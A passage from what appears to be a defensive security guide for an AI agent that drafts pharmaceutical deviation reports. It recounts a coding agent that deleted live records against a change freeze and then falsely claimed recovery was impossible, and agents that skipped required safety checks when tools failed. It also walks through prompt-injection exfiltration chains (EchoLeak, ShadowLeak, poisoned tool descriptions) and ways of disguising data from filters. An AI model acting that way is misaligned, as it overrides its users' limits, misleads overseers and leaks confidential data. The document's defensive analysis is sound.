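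Pattern matching looks for text of a known shape, such as a batch number with two letters and six digits. Staff can easily understand and test such a rule, but it can't distinguish a drying temperature from any other number. Exact matching uses a stored list of fingerprints, which are short values computed from confidential entries or from overlapping passages of confidential documents. The filter fingerprints outgoing text the same way and looks for matches. This method can recognise a paragraph copied from a master formula and raises few false alarms. A classifier is a model trained on examples of confidential and ordinary text. It can recognise a confidential passage that nobody has listed, but it misses more confidential text and wrongly flags more ordinary text.

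These methods work best against accidents, because an employee who attaches the wrong file is not trying to hide it. A hijacked agent can disguise data in seconds:

- Paraphrase replaces "60 °C for 45 min" with "sixty degrees for three quarters of an hour". Patterns and fingerprints miss the new wording, though a classifier may still catch it.
- Encoding replaces each character according to a fixed scheme. All three methods fail unless the filter recognises the scheme and reverses it first.
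- Encryption leaves nothing readable. A proxy can remove the encryption of the connection, but it cannot decrypt text that the sender encrypted separately.

A filter can refuse content it cannot read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the Copilot flaw, suggests flagging bursts of random-looking characters, which may be encoded data. This would suit the deviation agent, because its emails never need such strings. An attacker could still hide numbers in ordinary sentences, for example through word choice.

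Prompts sent to the model provider are harder to control. Li and colleagues argue that data-loss tools fail here because sensitive data can sit inside legitimate, encrypted requests, but they present no measurements to support this. The problem is more basic for the deviation agent, because a filter that looks for process data would flag nearly every prompt it sends.

A destination rule that stops the agent's machine from connecting to an attacker's server works however the agent disguises the data. Anthropic notes that any probabilistic defence misses some cases, but filters are still useful on permitted routes where confidential data doesn't belong. For example, an email to an excipient supplier should never contain a yield or a drying temperature, so a filter match there deserves attention.

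### EchoLeak as a chain of failures

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details on 11 June.

Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack from public information. The attacker sent an employee an email that read like a request to a human colleague but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.

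The program that displayed the answer tried to load the image immediately. It accepted images only from approved domains, so the image address pointed to an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received. That service contacted the attacker's server and delivered the data. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

| Link in the chain | What failed | What would have broken it |
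|---|---|---|
| The outside email reached the model together with internal files | Copilot did not separate sources by origin | Using only internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones |
| Copilot followed the email's instructions | The injection filter missed text addressed to a human reader | No reliable control |
| The answer contained an outside link | A filter removed links in one format but not in another | Removing outside links in every format, or displaying plain text |
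| The display program requested the image | It loaded images without a click | Loading no outside images |
| The request reached the attacker through Teams | An approved domain fetched any address for anyone | Approving exact functions, and none that fetch outside addresses |
| The employee noticed nothing | The email told Copilot not to mention it | A list of sources that ordinary software adds to each answer |

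The last control would only have helped someone notice the theft afterwards. Blocking outside images and approving exact functions are the strongest controls in the table, because neither depends on recognising an attacker's wording.

Reddy and Gujral mapped defences to the attack's steps, but they did not reproduce the attack or test the defences. According to their mapping, an allowlist of web addresses closes the Teams gap. That seems right only if the list's entries are more specific than whole domains, because the Teams domain was already on Copilot's list.

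Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is evidence of what an attacker could have done to a widely used product, but not of an actual theft.

The fix did not remove the underlying weakness. *SearchLeak* (2026), from the data security company Varonis, describes another attack chain in the same product a year later, which required one click from the victim. This time a safeguard acted only after the image request had gone out. As in EchoLeak, the data left through an approved Microsoft domain that fetched outside addresses. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too. Varonis advises customers to treat any approved domain that can fetch outside addresses as a possible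 leak.

The deviation agent could leak data in the same way without sending an email. If the quality system loads images from outside the company, an injected paragraph could make the agent put one in its draft report, and the data would leave when the approver opened the report. The quality system should therefore display drafts as plain text, or at least block outside images.

### The model provider as a destination

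Any allowlist for an agent with a hosted model has to include the model provider, which receives more confidential text than any other destination. An investigation of 40 steps can send it the same deviation record 40 times. Network rules cannot control what happens to that text afterwards. The manufacturer has to rely on the contract, which should settle several matters:

- **Retention.** Providers commonly keep prompts for a limited time to investigate abuse, and some agree to keep them for less time or not at all. Such an agreement may not cover every feature, such as stored files. A court can also order a provider to keep data it would otherwise delete.
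- **Training.** Consumer accounts often let the provider train models on conversations unless the user objects. Business contracts usually exclude this, but feedback that users submit may be an exception.
- **Region.** A promise to store data in the EU does not necessarily mean that the model runs there or that support staff work there.
- **Staff access.** The contract should state which employees and subcontractors may read prompts, for what reasons, and whether the provider logs their access.
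- **Changes and incidents.** The manufacturer needs advance notice of new terms and subcontractors, prompt notice of a breach, and some right to audit.

The existing Annex 11 requires formal agreements with third parties that provide or operate computerised systems, so an inspector can ask for this contract. Changes to its terms should go through change control even if the software stays the same.

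A manufacturer can use a model through the developer's public service, which many customers share, or through a private deployment, in which a cloud company runs the model within the manufacturer's own cloud account. It can also run an open-weight model on its own servers.

| | Public service | Private cloud deployment | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives prompts | The developer and its subcontractors | The cloud company, and the developer if the terms allow it | The manufacturer |
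| Retention | The provider's terms, sometimes negotiable | The customer's settings, within the cloud company's terms | The manufacturer decides |
| Training use | The contract has to exclude it | Usually excluded, but the contract should confirm it | None, unless the manufacturer trains the model |
| Region | Often a limited choice | The customer usually chooses | The manufacturer's own site |
| Staff access | The provider's staff | The cloud company's staff | The manufacturer's administrators |
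| Main weakness | The manufacturer depends on promises it can hardly check | It still depends on promises, and on its own settings | It has to secure the servers, and the model may be easier to hijack |

Self-hosting gives the best control over confidentiality, but strict egress rules reduce that advantage because they leave a hijacked agent few ways to steal data. Egress rules do not stop the agent from falsifying a report, which is more likely with a model that is easier to hijack. For most deviation records, a private cloud deployment of a model that resists hijacking, with data retention switched off, is probably the better compromise. Self-hosting makes more sense for the few documents that the company would not show to any outsider.

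Data can also leave from a provider's servers. Some providers run tools such as web search there, and requests from those tools never pass through the manufacturer's proxy. ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, exposed data this way. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's URL containing the results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's side, so the victim's company might not have seen it in its own monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw within about two months after it was reported, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real users.

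Product documentation sometimes mentions this gap in places where few administrators will look. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that web search and web fetch in Claude Cowork bypass the product's network controls entirely. The deviation agent needs neither tool, and the model gateway should block any request that turns on a tool run by the provider.

### Egress rules for the deviation agent

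| Destination | Permitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | POST requests to one function and one model version, with the company's key | Other accounts, file storage and tools run by the provider |
| Quality system and laboratory database | Calls through the tool gateway | Direct connections |
| Supplier | An email from a fixed template to the address in the approved supplier list | Free text, attachments, links, copies and other recipients |
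| Websites, including images and links in PDFs | Nothing | Everything |
| Name lookups | The names needed for the permitted destinations | All other names |
| Software downloads | Nothing while the agent is running | Everything |
| Anything else | Nothing | Everything, with an entry in the log |

Restricting recipients is not enough, because an intruder may be reading the supplier's mailbox. The email tool should also give the agent almost no choice about the content. The agent selects the missing document, such as a certificate of analysis or a complaint response, from a list. Ordinary software then takes the recipient from the approved supplier list and the supplier's lot number from the purchase record, and inserts them into a standard message. Apart from the agent's choice of document, the message contains only facts that the supplier already has.

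That choice can still carry a little information, three bits per email if the list has eight documents. The 900 characters of process settings take up 7,200 bits at eight bits per character, so a hijacked agent would need 2,400 emails to send them. A limit of two emails per investigation makes this route useless for batch data.

Some requests will not fit the template. The investigator can write those emails herself or read the agent's draft before it is sent. Desai describes an approval screen that shows the actual recipients, subject and body, and a proxy that blocks the request if nobody answers. Free text still gives a hijacked agent more room to hide data than a template does, and a busy investigator may not recognise a drying temperature among the figures in a technical question. A data-loss filter for batch numbers and process values is useful here.

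The agent must not be able to edit the supplier list. Otherwise an attacker could send a message announcing a new contact address, the agent could update the list, and every later request made from the template would go to the attacker. Purchasing staff should confirm any new address by calling a phone number they already have on file.

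## Tool permissions and human approval

To keep the deviation agent from editing the supplier list, a developer could have ordinary software refuse every such edit. This is a control because it works whatever the model writes. Writing "never edit the supplier list" in the agent's instructions is only a request, which the model will usually follow.

### Why an instruction is not a control

*Authorization Boundaries*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a coding agent that deleted live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies on the ninth day of a software project, even though its user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential worked on the live system as well as the development version.

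Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured how well such instructions work. Jing told three hosted models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 proposed actions five times. The models permitted 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones, such as those using an unusual spelling of a file path. These figures probably overstate the danger when a person answers the approval requests, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone could grant its own request. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, so a company that tested such an instruction once would learn little about the next run.

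A policy engine is ordinary software outside the model that applies fixed rules to each action an agent proposes. In a reference design from Microsoft, agents submit every tool call to such an engine, which can allow it, deny it, require approval or mask data. Text injected through a supplier's PDF can change what the agent proposes but not the rules, because the engine doesn't read the PDF. The engine contains no AI, so a manufacturer can validate it like any other computerised system under Annex 11.

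The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a catalogue of testable requirements from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security. According to Jing's summary, it requires application logic or a policy engine, rather than the model itself, to enforce access decisions for an agent's actions. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including one on agents, and three levels of assurance. OWASP recommends at least the second level for most production systems and lists regulated industries under the third. The standard is not a GMP rule, but a manufacturer can cite it when an inspector asks why the agent is not allowed to control its own access.

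The engine also needs a way to handle calls that nobody anticipated. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends denying access by default, because rules are complex and people make mistakes when writing them.

### Four questions about each tool

OWASP's 2026 list of the main risks in language model applications ranks "excessive agency" third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means that a system has more power than its task needs. A manufacturer can look for it by asking four questions about every action an agent could take:

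- Does the action only read, or does it also write?
- Can staff fully undo it?
- Does it touch a GMP record?
- Does it send anything outside the company?

An action that only reads the records of the current investigation can run freely. If an action writes something that staff can undo, the company limits its inputs. If staff can't undo it, or if it sends data outside the company, either ordinary software sets nearly all of the content or a person approves it first. The agent gets no tool for changing or signing approved GMP records. An approval step for those actions would save no work, because the approver could do them directly under her own login.

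| Action | Writes? | Can staff undo it? | GMP record? | Sends data outside? | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this deviation, its laboratory results and approved procedures | No | Nothing to undo | Reads only | No | Allowed |
| Search earlier deviations | No | Nothing to undo | Reads only | No | Limited to the set that software defined for this investigation |
| Open a supplier PDF | No | Nothing to undo | Reads only | No | Limited to scanned files attached to this deviation |
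| Save the investigation report | Yes | Yes, from earlier versions | Yes | No | Limited to this deviation's report, in draft status |
| Request a missing document by template email | Yes | No | No | Yes | Limited to the approved address and two emails |
| Send the supplier a free-text email | Yes | No | No | Yes | Approval required |
| Read a deviation outside the defined set | No | Nothing to undo | Reads only | No | Approval required |
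| Change a laboratory result or an approved report | Yes | Not reliably | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Approve or sign a report, or close a deviation | Yes | Not reliably | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Edit the supplier list or the agent's own permissions | Yes | Perhaps too late | Possibly | No | Forbidden |

The search of earlier deviations is read-only, but it still has a limit because the text it returns stays in the agent's input and a later call could send it out. The table doesn't count the text that each step sends to the model provider. Staff can't recall the template email, but it needs no approval because the agent chooses only the type of document, so an approver would have almost nothing to judge.

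The owner of the quality process should answer the four questions with the developers, who may not know, for instance, that a "comments" field is part of the GMP record.

### One rule and two calls

The rule for the template email could look like this:

```
RULE request_supplier_document
  PERMIT the call only if
    call.deviation = run.deviation
    AND status(report for run.deviation) = "draft"
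    AND call.recipient = approved_address(supplier of run.lot)
    AND call.document is on the list of document types
    AND emails already sent in this run < 2
  OTHERWISE refuse the call and log the failed condition
```

Suppose the certificate of analysis is missing from deviation 1042. The agent calls the tool with that deviation number and the document type "certificate of analysis", and the email tool fills in the supplier's address. The policy engine gets the run's deviation number from the token created when the investigator signed in. It looks up the report's status in the quality system and the address in the approved supplier list, and counts earlier emails in its own log. All five conditions hold, so the tool gateway passes the call on and the email goes out.

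Suppose a PDF contains a hidden instruction to the agent to send a batch comparison to a "technical contact". The tool has no field for a comparison, but the agent tries to put the contact's address in the call. The address is not the one on the supplier list, so the engine refuses the call and logs the recipient as the failed condition. The email tool fills in the address itself, but the engine still checks the recipient in case someone has altered the tool.

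The rule takes no facts from the agent's account of the situation. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) tested this principle on ordinary web applications with a guard that reads a record's owner from the application's database, so an attacker gains nothing by writing "I own this" in a request. On one test application, a version that applied fixed checks first and used a language model only for unclear cases blocked all 150 attacks and none of 810 harmless requests. A single model acting as judge blocked 83% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 7.9% of the harmless requests. The 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so the result is better evidence of consistency than of protection against new kinds of attack.

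### Permitted calls that combine into harm

A series of tool calls can do damage even when each call satisfies its own rule. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed how an outsider could compromise releases of Cline, an AI coding tool. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the steps. An agent that sorted users' problem reports followed an instruction injected into a report's title and installed a malicious package. The package tampered with stored build files, through which the attacker could reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software. Reading reports and installing packages are both normal steps in software development.

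The deviation agent has a similar combination of permissions. It may search earlier deviations and open supplier PDFs, and with approval it may send a free-text email. A sequence rule restricts actions based on what has already happened in the run. For example, software could load all the internal records before the agent opens its first supplier PDF. Once the PDF was open, the engine would refuse further searches without approval, so injected text could not determine which records the agent reads. However, a certificate sometimes gives a legitimate reason to look at another batch, and the investigator would then have to approve the search.

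The engine needs the run's history to apply such a rule. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a policy engine in public preview, is stateless, meaning it stores nothing between decisions. The surrounding software has to submit a complete snapshot for each decision, and a sequence rule works only if that snapshot includes the earlier calls.

Sequence rules also have to hold when a tool breaks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied agents whose tasks included a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it. They made tools fail on purpose to see whether the agents would work around the missing step. The agents dropped a required protection in 41 of 249 runs in which the protective tool failed, compared with 9 of 247 runs with random failures. In 39 of the 50 runs in which the agent dropped a protection, it still completed its task, so a user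 who checked only the result would not have noticed the omission. An attacker could cause such a failure without injecting any text, for instance by using up the quota of a shared scanning service.

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues counted 68 runs in which agents kept planning unprotected operations after receiving genuine notice that a check had failed. Their system enforces each requirement by storing it separately from the agent's plan and checking it again immediately before the action takes effect. In a test of 864 runs, 576 of them with enforcement, all 97 violations occurred in the runs without it. The engine should let the deviation agent open a supplier PDF only if a scan record exists for that exact file. If the scanner is down, the agent has to wait.

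A rule on data origin restricts where a value may come from. For example, the supplier's address may come from the approved list but never from a PDF, and a moisture result in the draft must match the laboratory database. These rules work well for addresses, numbers and dates, but poorly for a sentence attributing a problem to warehouse humidity. The model has mixed all its sources by the time it writes that sentence, so the engine cannot determine which document the idea came from. Some agent designs address this by tracking how information flows through the agent.

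### What separation of duties achieved in a test

Jing divided an agent's work among four roles to apply separation of duties (called "segregation of duties" in the draft revision of Annex 11). A planner drafts actions, a policy gate checks them, an executor runs only what the gate has cleared, and an auditor reviews the log. The test had 313 cases: 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous tasks, 122 disguised dangerous commands, 31 cases in which someone tampered with an action after approval, and 32 in which part of the control system was broken.

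| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

The attack figures cover the 117 disguised commands that could run. The sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. A company that installed only the policy gate would therefore get much less protection than the headline figure suggests.

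Six of 54 harmless tasks failed (11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 22%). The gate approved all six, but the sandbox blocked files in a temporary folder that the gate's rules allowed. Making the two sets of rules consistent would probably recover some of these tasks. This failure rate is tolerable for the deviation agent because an investigator can finish the report by hand.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. The simulation predicted that five of 94 commands would take effect. When Jing ran those 94 for real, five did, but they were five different commands. The full system also has a false-allow rate of 23.0%, apparently for the 74 openly dangerous operations, again counting unanswered approval requests as permission. Jing is the sole author and tested one Windows computer, and many of the cases used commands typed as free text. An agent with a few narrow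 tools gives an attacker fewer ways to disguise an action, so these rates don't transfer to the deviation agent.

The test also found four programming defects that design review had missed. One made the gate refuse every action of certain kinds, which looked like strictness in the overall figures. Another lost 9.7% of log entries when two programs wrote at once and 31.3% when eight did, until Jing added a lock. A manufacturer with several agents writing to one audit trail should test for lost entries.

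### Tools as a way in

Tool descriptions are part of the model's input, so whoever writes one can try to give the agent instructions. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* describes how the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with tools connected over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The description looked harmless to the user but contained hidden instructions to send out private data. Unlike a doctored certificate, which affects one investigation, a doctored tool description affects every investigation in which the agent has that tool.

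OWASP (2025) includes poisoned tools and other components among its ten main risks for agents. SC Media reports that OWASP linked its list to 2025 incidents in which attackers hijacked developers' agents through public problem reports and tool metadata, and placed malicious agents in open directories to intercept data.

An unreviewed server can do harm even if the agent never calls it. If an analyst connects the deviation agent to a free MCP server that converts units, the model receives the converter's description in the same input as the email tool's description. Instructions in the converter's description could then change how the model uses the email tool. A server can also change after review. If staff approve a description in March and the vendor rewrites it in June, the agent will read the new text the next time it starts.

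An approved and versioned tool register prevents most of this. It lists each tool's owner, version, class from the four questions, input limits, tests and approver, along with a hash of its description and input format. The tool gateway offers the agent only registered tools and compares each tool's current hash with the registered one at every start. If they differ, the tool stays unavailable until the change has gone through change control. Staff can withdraw a compromised tool from every agent with one entry in the register.

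AISVS supports several of these measures. According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the standard's chapter on MCP covers server allowlists, authorisation for individual tools, message format checks, and screening of tool responses for injected instructions before they reach the model.

The register offers less protection for tools that run on a vendor's servers, because the vendor can change the code without changing the description. The manufacturer can run its own copy of such a tool and record a hash of the code. If that is impossible, it should send the tool no confidential data and check any output before it enters a GMP record.

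### What the approver has to see

When an action needs approval, the agent's software pauses before calling the function that would carry it out. In one pattern from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the software returns the function's name and input values to the manufacturer's application, which asks a person to approve or reject the call. The agent must not have access to that application, or it could approve its own request.

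For a free-text email, the approval screen should show the complete message as it will be sent, the recipient's actual address, and whether that address is on the approved list. It should also list the outside documents the agent opened beforehand and mark any batch numbers or process values in the text. It should leave out the agent's justification, which could mislead the approver. If nobody answers before the request expires, it should count as a refusal, as it does in Jing's system.

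An approval must apply only to the content that the person saw. An early version of Jing's system checked the stated intention but not the file that would run, so an attacker could swap the file after approval. In two of seven variants of this attack, the system deleted a decoy file. Checking the file immediately before execution raised the share of blocked changes from 61.3% to 90.3%. In a later version, an agent could still reuse some approvals. That version blocked 77.8% of reuse attempts, and limiting each approval to a single use raised this to 100%.

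An approval step is also useless if an attacker can avoid triggering it. In March 2026 PromptArmor found that an instruction hidden in a public code repository could make an agent from the data company Snowflake run a harmful command without approval. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* explains that the software that decided which commands needed approval did not inspect code nested inside a certain kind of expression. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. A tool that accepts only a document type from a fixed list does not have this problem, because an attacker cannot nest a command in its input.

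### Approval fatigue and over-reliance

People who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. They may also rely on a system because it has usually been right. OWASP categorizes such weaknesses as "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* links to a lack of human approval for high-impact actions. The category does not measure how often this happens. Jing notes that people are persuadable but did not test how often real approvers accept a bad request. The closest evidence from a factory is Bhandari's case, in which approvers overlooked one site's missing high-risk classifications.

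Approvers are probably more likely to catch harmful requests when they have fewer requests to review. Suppose a company runs 500 investigations a year and the agent requests approval 20 times in each. If five of those 10,000 requests are harmful, an approver sees one harmful request in 2,000. If fixed rules handle the routine calls and the agent needs approval only once in every two investigations, there are 250 requests, and the same five harmful requests are one in 50. The approver can also spend 40 times as long on each request. For this reason, the permission table requires approval for only two kinds of action.

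Sending approvers fewer requests does not prove that they read them, but a company can test this by planting errors, such as an email draft that contains a yield or a report whose stated cause contradicts the laboratory result. Staff should run the test in a training copy of the quality system so that no false entry reaches a real record. A small test gives only a rough estimate. An approver who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. These tests could also help a company monitor operators under clause 3.3 of draft Annex 22.

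Approval times are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A reviewer who approves 300 requests in a row at three seconds each is probably not reading them. If the reviewer spends a minute on each and still approves all 300, the requests may all have been good.

To reduce over-reliance on the agent, the investigator can write down the probable cause from the laboratory data before she opens the agent's draft. If her cause differs from the agent's, she has a specific reason to check the sources. This uses up some of the time the agent saves, so a company might require it only for deviations that could affect patients. A second approver may also help with rare and serious actions, although each approver may assume that the other has checked.

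### Approving an action and reviewing a report

Approving a tool call is a different decision from the quality unit's review of a document. When an agent asks to send an email, the investigator can decide in a minute or two whether that message may go to that address. The quality unit has to decide whether the evidence in the finished report supports the stated cause, whether other batches are affected, and whether the corrective action will work. It needs the source records as well as the report to do this, and FDA interprets its rules as making this review the quality unit's legal duty.

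Neither decision can replace the other. The review comes after emails have been sent, so it cannot stop them. An investigator who approved every email and search has still not judged the root cause. A false certificate may have misdirected the investigation from the start, even though she approved each step.

The two decisions should therefore have separate records. An approved tool call belongs in the gateway's log, with the exact content, the approver and the time. The review belongs in the quality system, with a signature stating that the signer has reviewed the report. If the software displays both as "approved", an inspector or a hurried colleague could mistake a dozen approved tool calls for evidence of a review.

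## Agent designs that limit what injected text can do

Permission rules and approval steps deal with a harmful call after the agent has proposed it. A company can also design the agent so that untrusted text never reaches the part that chooses the calls. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, base such designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or its environment. The agent's output also should not leak data through a link or mislead another agent later.

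General-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to meet this standard reliably, according to the paper. An agent built for one job has a better chance if its developers accept limits on what it can do. The paper describes six patterns for setting such limits and recommends combining them.

### Six patterns

In the action-selector pattern, the model can only pick actions from a fixed list. An operator types a request, the model picks an action such as "open the cleaning procedure for this machine", and ordinary software shows the operator the result. The result never goes back to the model, so text hidden in a procedure cannot influence it. If an operator pastes an outsider's text into the request, the model may still pick the wrong action, but only from the list. This pattern is enough for a help screen on the shop floor, but not for work that requires the model to read documents.

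In the plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. For a weekly report, the plan might be to read the open deviations and email a summary to the head of quality. An instruction hidden in a deviation record can't add another call, but it can change the summary. Harmless-looking tools can also be a problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still move confidential ones to a public drive.

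The map-reduce pattern handles each document separately. Suppose staff want to know how many of 300 certificates report moisture close to the limit. A separate model reads each certificate and can return only yes or no, and ordinary software counts the answers. A doctored certificate can falsify only its own answer, though a dishonest supplier that wrote all 300 could still distort the total.

Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. It divides the work between a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data and has no tools. For example, the quarantined model finds a lot number in a supplier's notice, and ordinary software stores it under the name LOT. The privileged model then calls a record search on LOT without seeing its content. This would work well for filing supplier notices under the right purchase record.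 Injected text cannot control which tools are used, but it can change the stored value. It can also make the quarantined model hide data or new instructions in any reply that model drafts.

In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program before it sees any data. This pattern would suit a yearly review of a product's batches. The program could read each batch's results, calculate trends, have a quarantined model classify the operators' comments, and fill in a table. Staff can inspect the program before it runs. Text in a comment can affect how the quarantined model classifies that comment, but it cannot add a step to the program.

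Context minimisation protects against the user's own text, which most of the other patterns treat as safe. The system turns the user's request into a database query, then deletes the request before a model words the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. The model finds the relevant passages and the software displays only those, so a user cannot make the chatbot give its own medical advice. A user could still manipulate the search so that it omits a contraindication. The paper assumes that the leaflets are safe because the pharmaceutical industry is heavily regulated, but a manufacturer cannot assume the same of a supplier's certificates.

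### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines code-then-execute with the two-model design and keeps track of where each value came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, a privileged model turns the user's trusted request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the deviation agent, a simplified program might look like this:

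```
certificate = open_pdf(deviation_1042, "certificate of analysis")
moisture    = quarantined_model("Find the moisture result", certificate)
earlier     = search_deviations(same_excipient, last_two_years)
report      = quarantined_model("Draft the report", moisture, earlier)
save_draft(deviation_1042, report)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it runs the second line, the quarantined model reads the hidden paragraph in the certificate. That model has no tools, and the program contains no email call, so the paragraph cannot make the agent send anything. It can only change the value stored as "moisture", which can in turn change the report.

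Labels protect the calls that the program does contain. The interpreter records each value's sources and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Suppose the program also has the quarantined model write an email to the supplier, using both the certificate and the earlier deviations. The hidden paragraph could make that model copy old process settings into the email. But the email inherits the label of the earlier deviations, which only quality staff may read, so the supplier is not a permitted reader.

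Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its inputs and their labels, then permits or refuses it. Here the policy refuses the call because the supplier is not a permitted reader. An ordinary policy engine cannot trace an idea in free text to the document it came from. CaMeL's labels can do so only roughly, because a sentence based on five documents carries the labels of all five.

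CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a long run may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the run. Their software maps the program's possible paths and tests them against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that nobody disconnects a computer from the network without approval. A factory could require a malware scan before the agent opens any PDF. If a path breaks a rule, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

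### What reruns of CaMeL found

Several teams have rerun CaMeL, mostly on versions of AgentDojo. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split each task among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models, with and without CaMeL. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which Peters-Gill and colleagues warn may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak for it. They left CaMeL's policy checks off, so the improvement came from separating the models. The test was not independent, because Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop CaMeL.

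In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured what the policy checks add. They ran 16 banking tasks three times each and counted only the attack runs that finished.

| Model | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

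Separation alone stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The comparison did not include a fully undefended agent, so it cannot show how much separation alone reduced the number of completed tasks.

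Other reruns also found strong security and poor task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. In *CapLite* (2026), which tested agents built on small models, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which used newly generated attack cases, CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% with a utility score of 27.5%. A filter in the same test let through 7.5% of attacks but kept utility at 90%. The percentages from this test are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests it had about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack.

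Most of these tests used a fixed set of attacks rather than adaptive ones. This matters less for CaMeL than for a filter, because rewording an injection does not insert a new call into the program that the privileged model has already written.

A looser version of the design may not give the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a "CaMeL-style" control adapted for agents that work through a command shell, and found no clear reduction in attack success. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation. A manufacturer should still ask any vendor who advertises such a design whether the product keeps untrusted text from the planning model and whether it tracks labels.

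### How injected text gets past the separation

In one of the banking tasks, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policy checks off, CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose the actions. A factory would create the same problem by asking an agent to "carry out the corrective actions in the supplier's letter".

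Labels can also get lost. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a longer piece of text. They also found that a program could reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, because CaMeL adds the secret's label only if the program changes the variable. These are flaws in one implementation, but they show that a manufacturer would have to test the label tracking itself.

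Untrusted text can become an instruction when one agent passes it to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the applicant database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version.

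### The deviation agent, redesigned

The deviation agent can combine the two-model design with separate processing of each document. Developers write the workflow once, as ordinary code based on the company's investigation procedure, so no model has to plan anything.

1. The investigator starts the run. Code loads the deviation record, the laboratory results, the procedures and the permitted set of earlier deviations.
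2. A quarantined model reads one supplier PDF and fills in a form. It has no tools and sees no internal records.
3. Code checks every field. If one fails, the investigator reads the PDF and completes the form herself.
4. If a required document is missing, code sends the template email to the approved address.
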